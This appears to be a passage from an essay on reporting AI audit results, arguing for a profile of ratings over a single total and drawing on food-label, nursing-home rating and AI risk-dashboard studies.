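The best label was a single grade, but another single grade did worse than the profile, so a label's design matters as well as whether it is a profile or a summary. In *Impact of different food label formats on healthiness evaluation and food choice*, a traffic-light profile produced the highest share of correct answers for 19 of 28 pairs of foods, while a cruder summary, a simple tick for healthy products, did so for only four.

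All these food experiments test how quickly people find a ranking that is assumed to be correct. A single grade will do well on that test if it encodes the ranking. When an audit has no justified total, its ratings establish a correct order only where one system dominates another. A grade that put A above B would lead readers to a ranking that nobody has shown to be correct.

People can understand a score without knowing its limits. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a website that grades AI models on four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including cyber attacks and loss of human control. They asked 21 volunteers to explore it and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many gave a 4 or a 5.

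| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I see a worst-case or an average result | 17 |
| I can easily find the sources and limitations behind a score | 15 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The site makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

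The study surveyed a small group of people who were easy to recruit, and it recorded what they believed they understood without testing them. Still, half the participants weren't confident about the limits of the score, even on a site designed to explain them. That is a reason to print, beside the ratings, the claims an auditor may not make.

### Will readers add up the ratings anyway?

Some readers will combine the ratings in a profile in their heads, and no layout can prevent it. But they may not weight the ratings equally. Scarborough, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Reds are more important than greens*, showed pairs of traffic light labels to 183 British supermarket customers, who made 3,321 choices about which food was healthier. Having more reds than the other food cut a food's odds of being chosen by a factor of 11.4, while having more greens raised them by a factor of 6.1. The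 ratings for saturated fat and salt also influenced people more than those for sugar and total fat.

Scarborough and colleagues then looked for the colour values that best matched these choices. With red at 0 and green at 0.25, amber came out at 0.15, so the step from red to amber counted 1.5 times as much as the step from amber to green. These shoppers were mostly over 45 and unusually well educated, so the exact figures may not hold for others. But they evidently had their own views about weights and steps, and a published plain sum would have replaced those views with equal weights and equal steps.

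A reader who adds up the ratings for a private decision also does less harm than an auditor who publishes a total, because nobody else will mistake the reader's total for a finding of the audit. The auditor can still explain what a total would hide. *From a Student's Question to the Half-Derivative* gives the example of two students who each score 10 points over seven criteria. One calculates correctly but can't explain what part of the calculation means, and the other understands the idea but makes mistakes in algebra, so they need different lessons.

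Readers who want a simple rule can use one that doesn't add scores. A study of processed foods, *Evaluation of energy density and levels of fat, sugar, and salt*, classified a product as unhealthy if it had at least one red light. An audit's gates work similarly, and printing a failure in the first row of the table gives hurried readers the most important fact about A.

### Companies will quote their best rating

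A's maker could truthfully advertise a top rating for Information, and the more dimensions an audit has, the easier it is to make such a claim. If three equally good systems were ranked at random on each of five dimensions, each would have an 87% chance of coming first on at least one.

Publishing a total doesn't solve this, because companies can quote totals selectively too. With the plain sum, A's maker could advertise first place in the whole audit, which is more misleading than a true statement about Information. Newspapers also leave out weak ratings when they have an overall grade to print, as they did with the Future of Life Institute's letter grades.

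A better remedy is to write a short summary of each system for others to quote. The summary for A could be: "System A fails the requirement on Authority to stop. It is rated 4 for Information, Competence and Time to act, and 3 for Record keeping." An auditing firm can make its clients agree to quote the whole summary or none of it. It can't bind journalists or competitors, but a short summary is easy for them to copy. Buyers can protect themselves by deciding which dimensions matter to them before they see any ratings. *When No Benchmark Exists* gives the same advice to teams choosing between AI models.

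### Does a profile leave the hard part to the reader?

The most serious objection to reporting only a profile is that someone who knows much less than the auditor then has to weigh the dimensions, and the clinician experiment suggests that the result can be poor. An auditor may have spent weeks with the three systems, while the manager who has to buy one may have an hour.

The auditor can take over much of this work without adding the ratings. In the invented audit, the statements below the table rule out C for anyone who can choose B, and they rule out A for anyone who accepts the gate. The auditor can also explain what the remaining differences mean in practice, for example that A might suit a buyer who keeps an engineer on call with a stop button.

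The auditor's expertise doesn't settle how much each dimension should matter to somebody else. The American government's star ratings for nursing homes, which rely on experts' judgement of how to combine the measures, show how much this can affect a total. In *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020) calculated a second rating from the preferences of residents and their families. They used a survey in which 4,310 people answered questions such as whether they would travel 30 minutes longer to visit a relative if 10% fewer residents had pressure sores.

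Both ratings used the same seven measures for 10,676 homes, but they gave the same number of stars to only 42% of the homes overall, and to 50% on the clinical measures alone. Mukamel and colleagues recommend publishing both, so that people can decide whether to follow the experts or other families. A home that gets five stars on both ratings is a fairly safe choice for people who share either set of priorities.

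Auditors can likewise publish a total beside the profile if they state the rule for calculating it, say whose weights they use and show how much the total could change. Prabhakar and colleagues report a total on these terms. They admit that the scores 1 to 5 don't represent equal steps, call their equal weights a baseline, and tell readers to start with the category results and the notes on the evidence. They also warn against interpreting small differences before testing them with other weights and checking how well the evaluators agree.

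Showing a total calculated by a second rule can reveal differences between models that the first total hides. The website by Emmerson and colleagues lets readers switch between two totals. Both use only reworded test questions and simulated work scenarios, leaving out the original wording, which a model may have seen in training. The average counts all of these, while the worst case counts only the one on which the model did worst. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash are practically tied on the average, with 72.4, 72.4 and 72.3 points, but in the worst case Llama scores 35.8 and the other two score 50.3 and 49.3. A reader who saw only the average would not know that Llama is much easier to lead astray by rewording a request or changing its setting.

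For the invented audit, the note beside the profile could say:

> With equal steps between levels and the regulator's weights, B scores 75, A 73 and C 63 out of 100. With the buyer's weights, A comes first. Changing the values assigned to the levels can put A last. B ranks above C in every case, and A fails the gate on "Authority to stop" regardless of the weights.

The range shows which parts of the ranking depend on choices that readers might not share, but it doesn't justify the total. The note belongs below the profile in the same type size, because many readers will read only a large number at the top.
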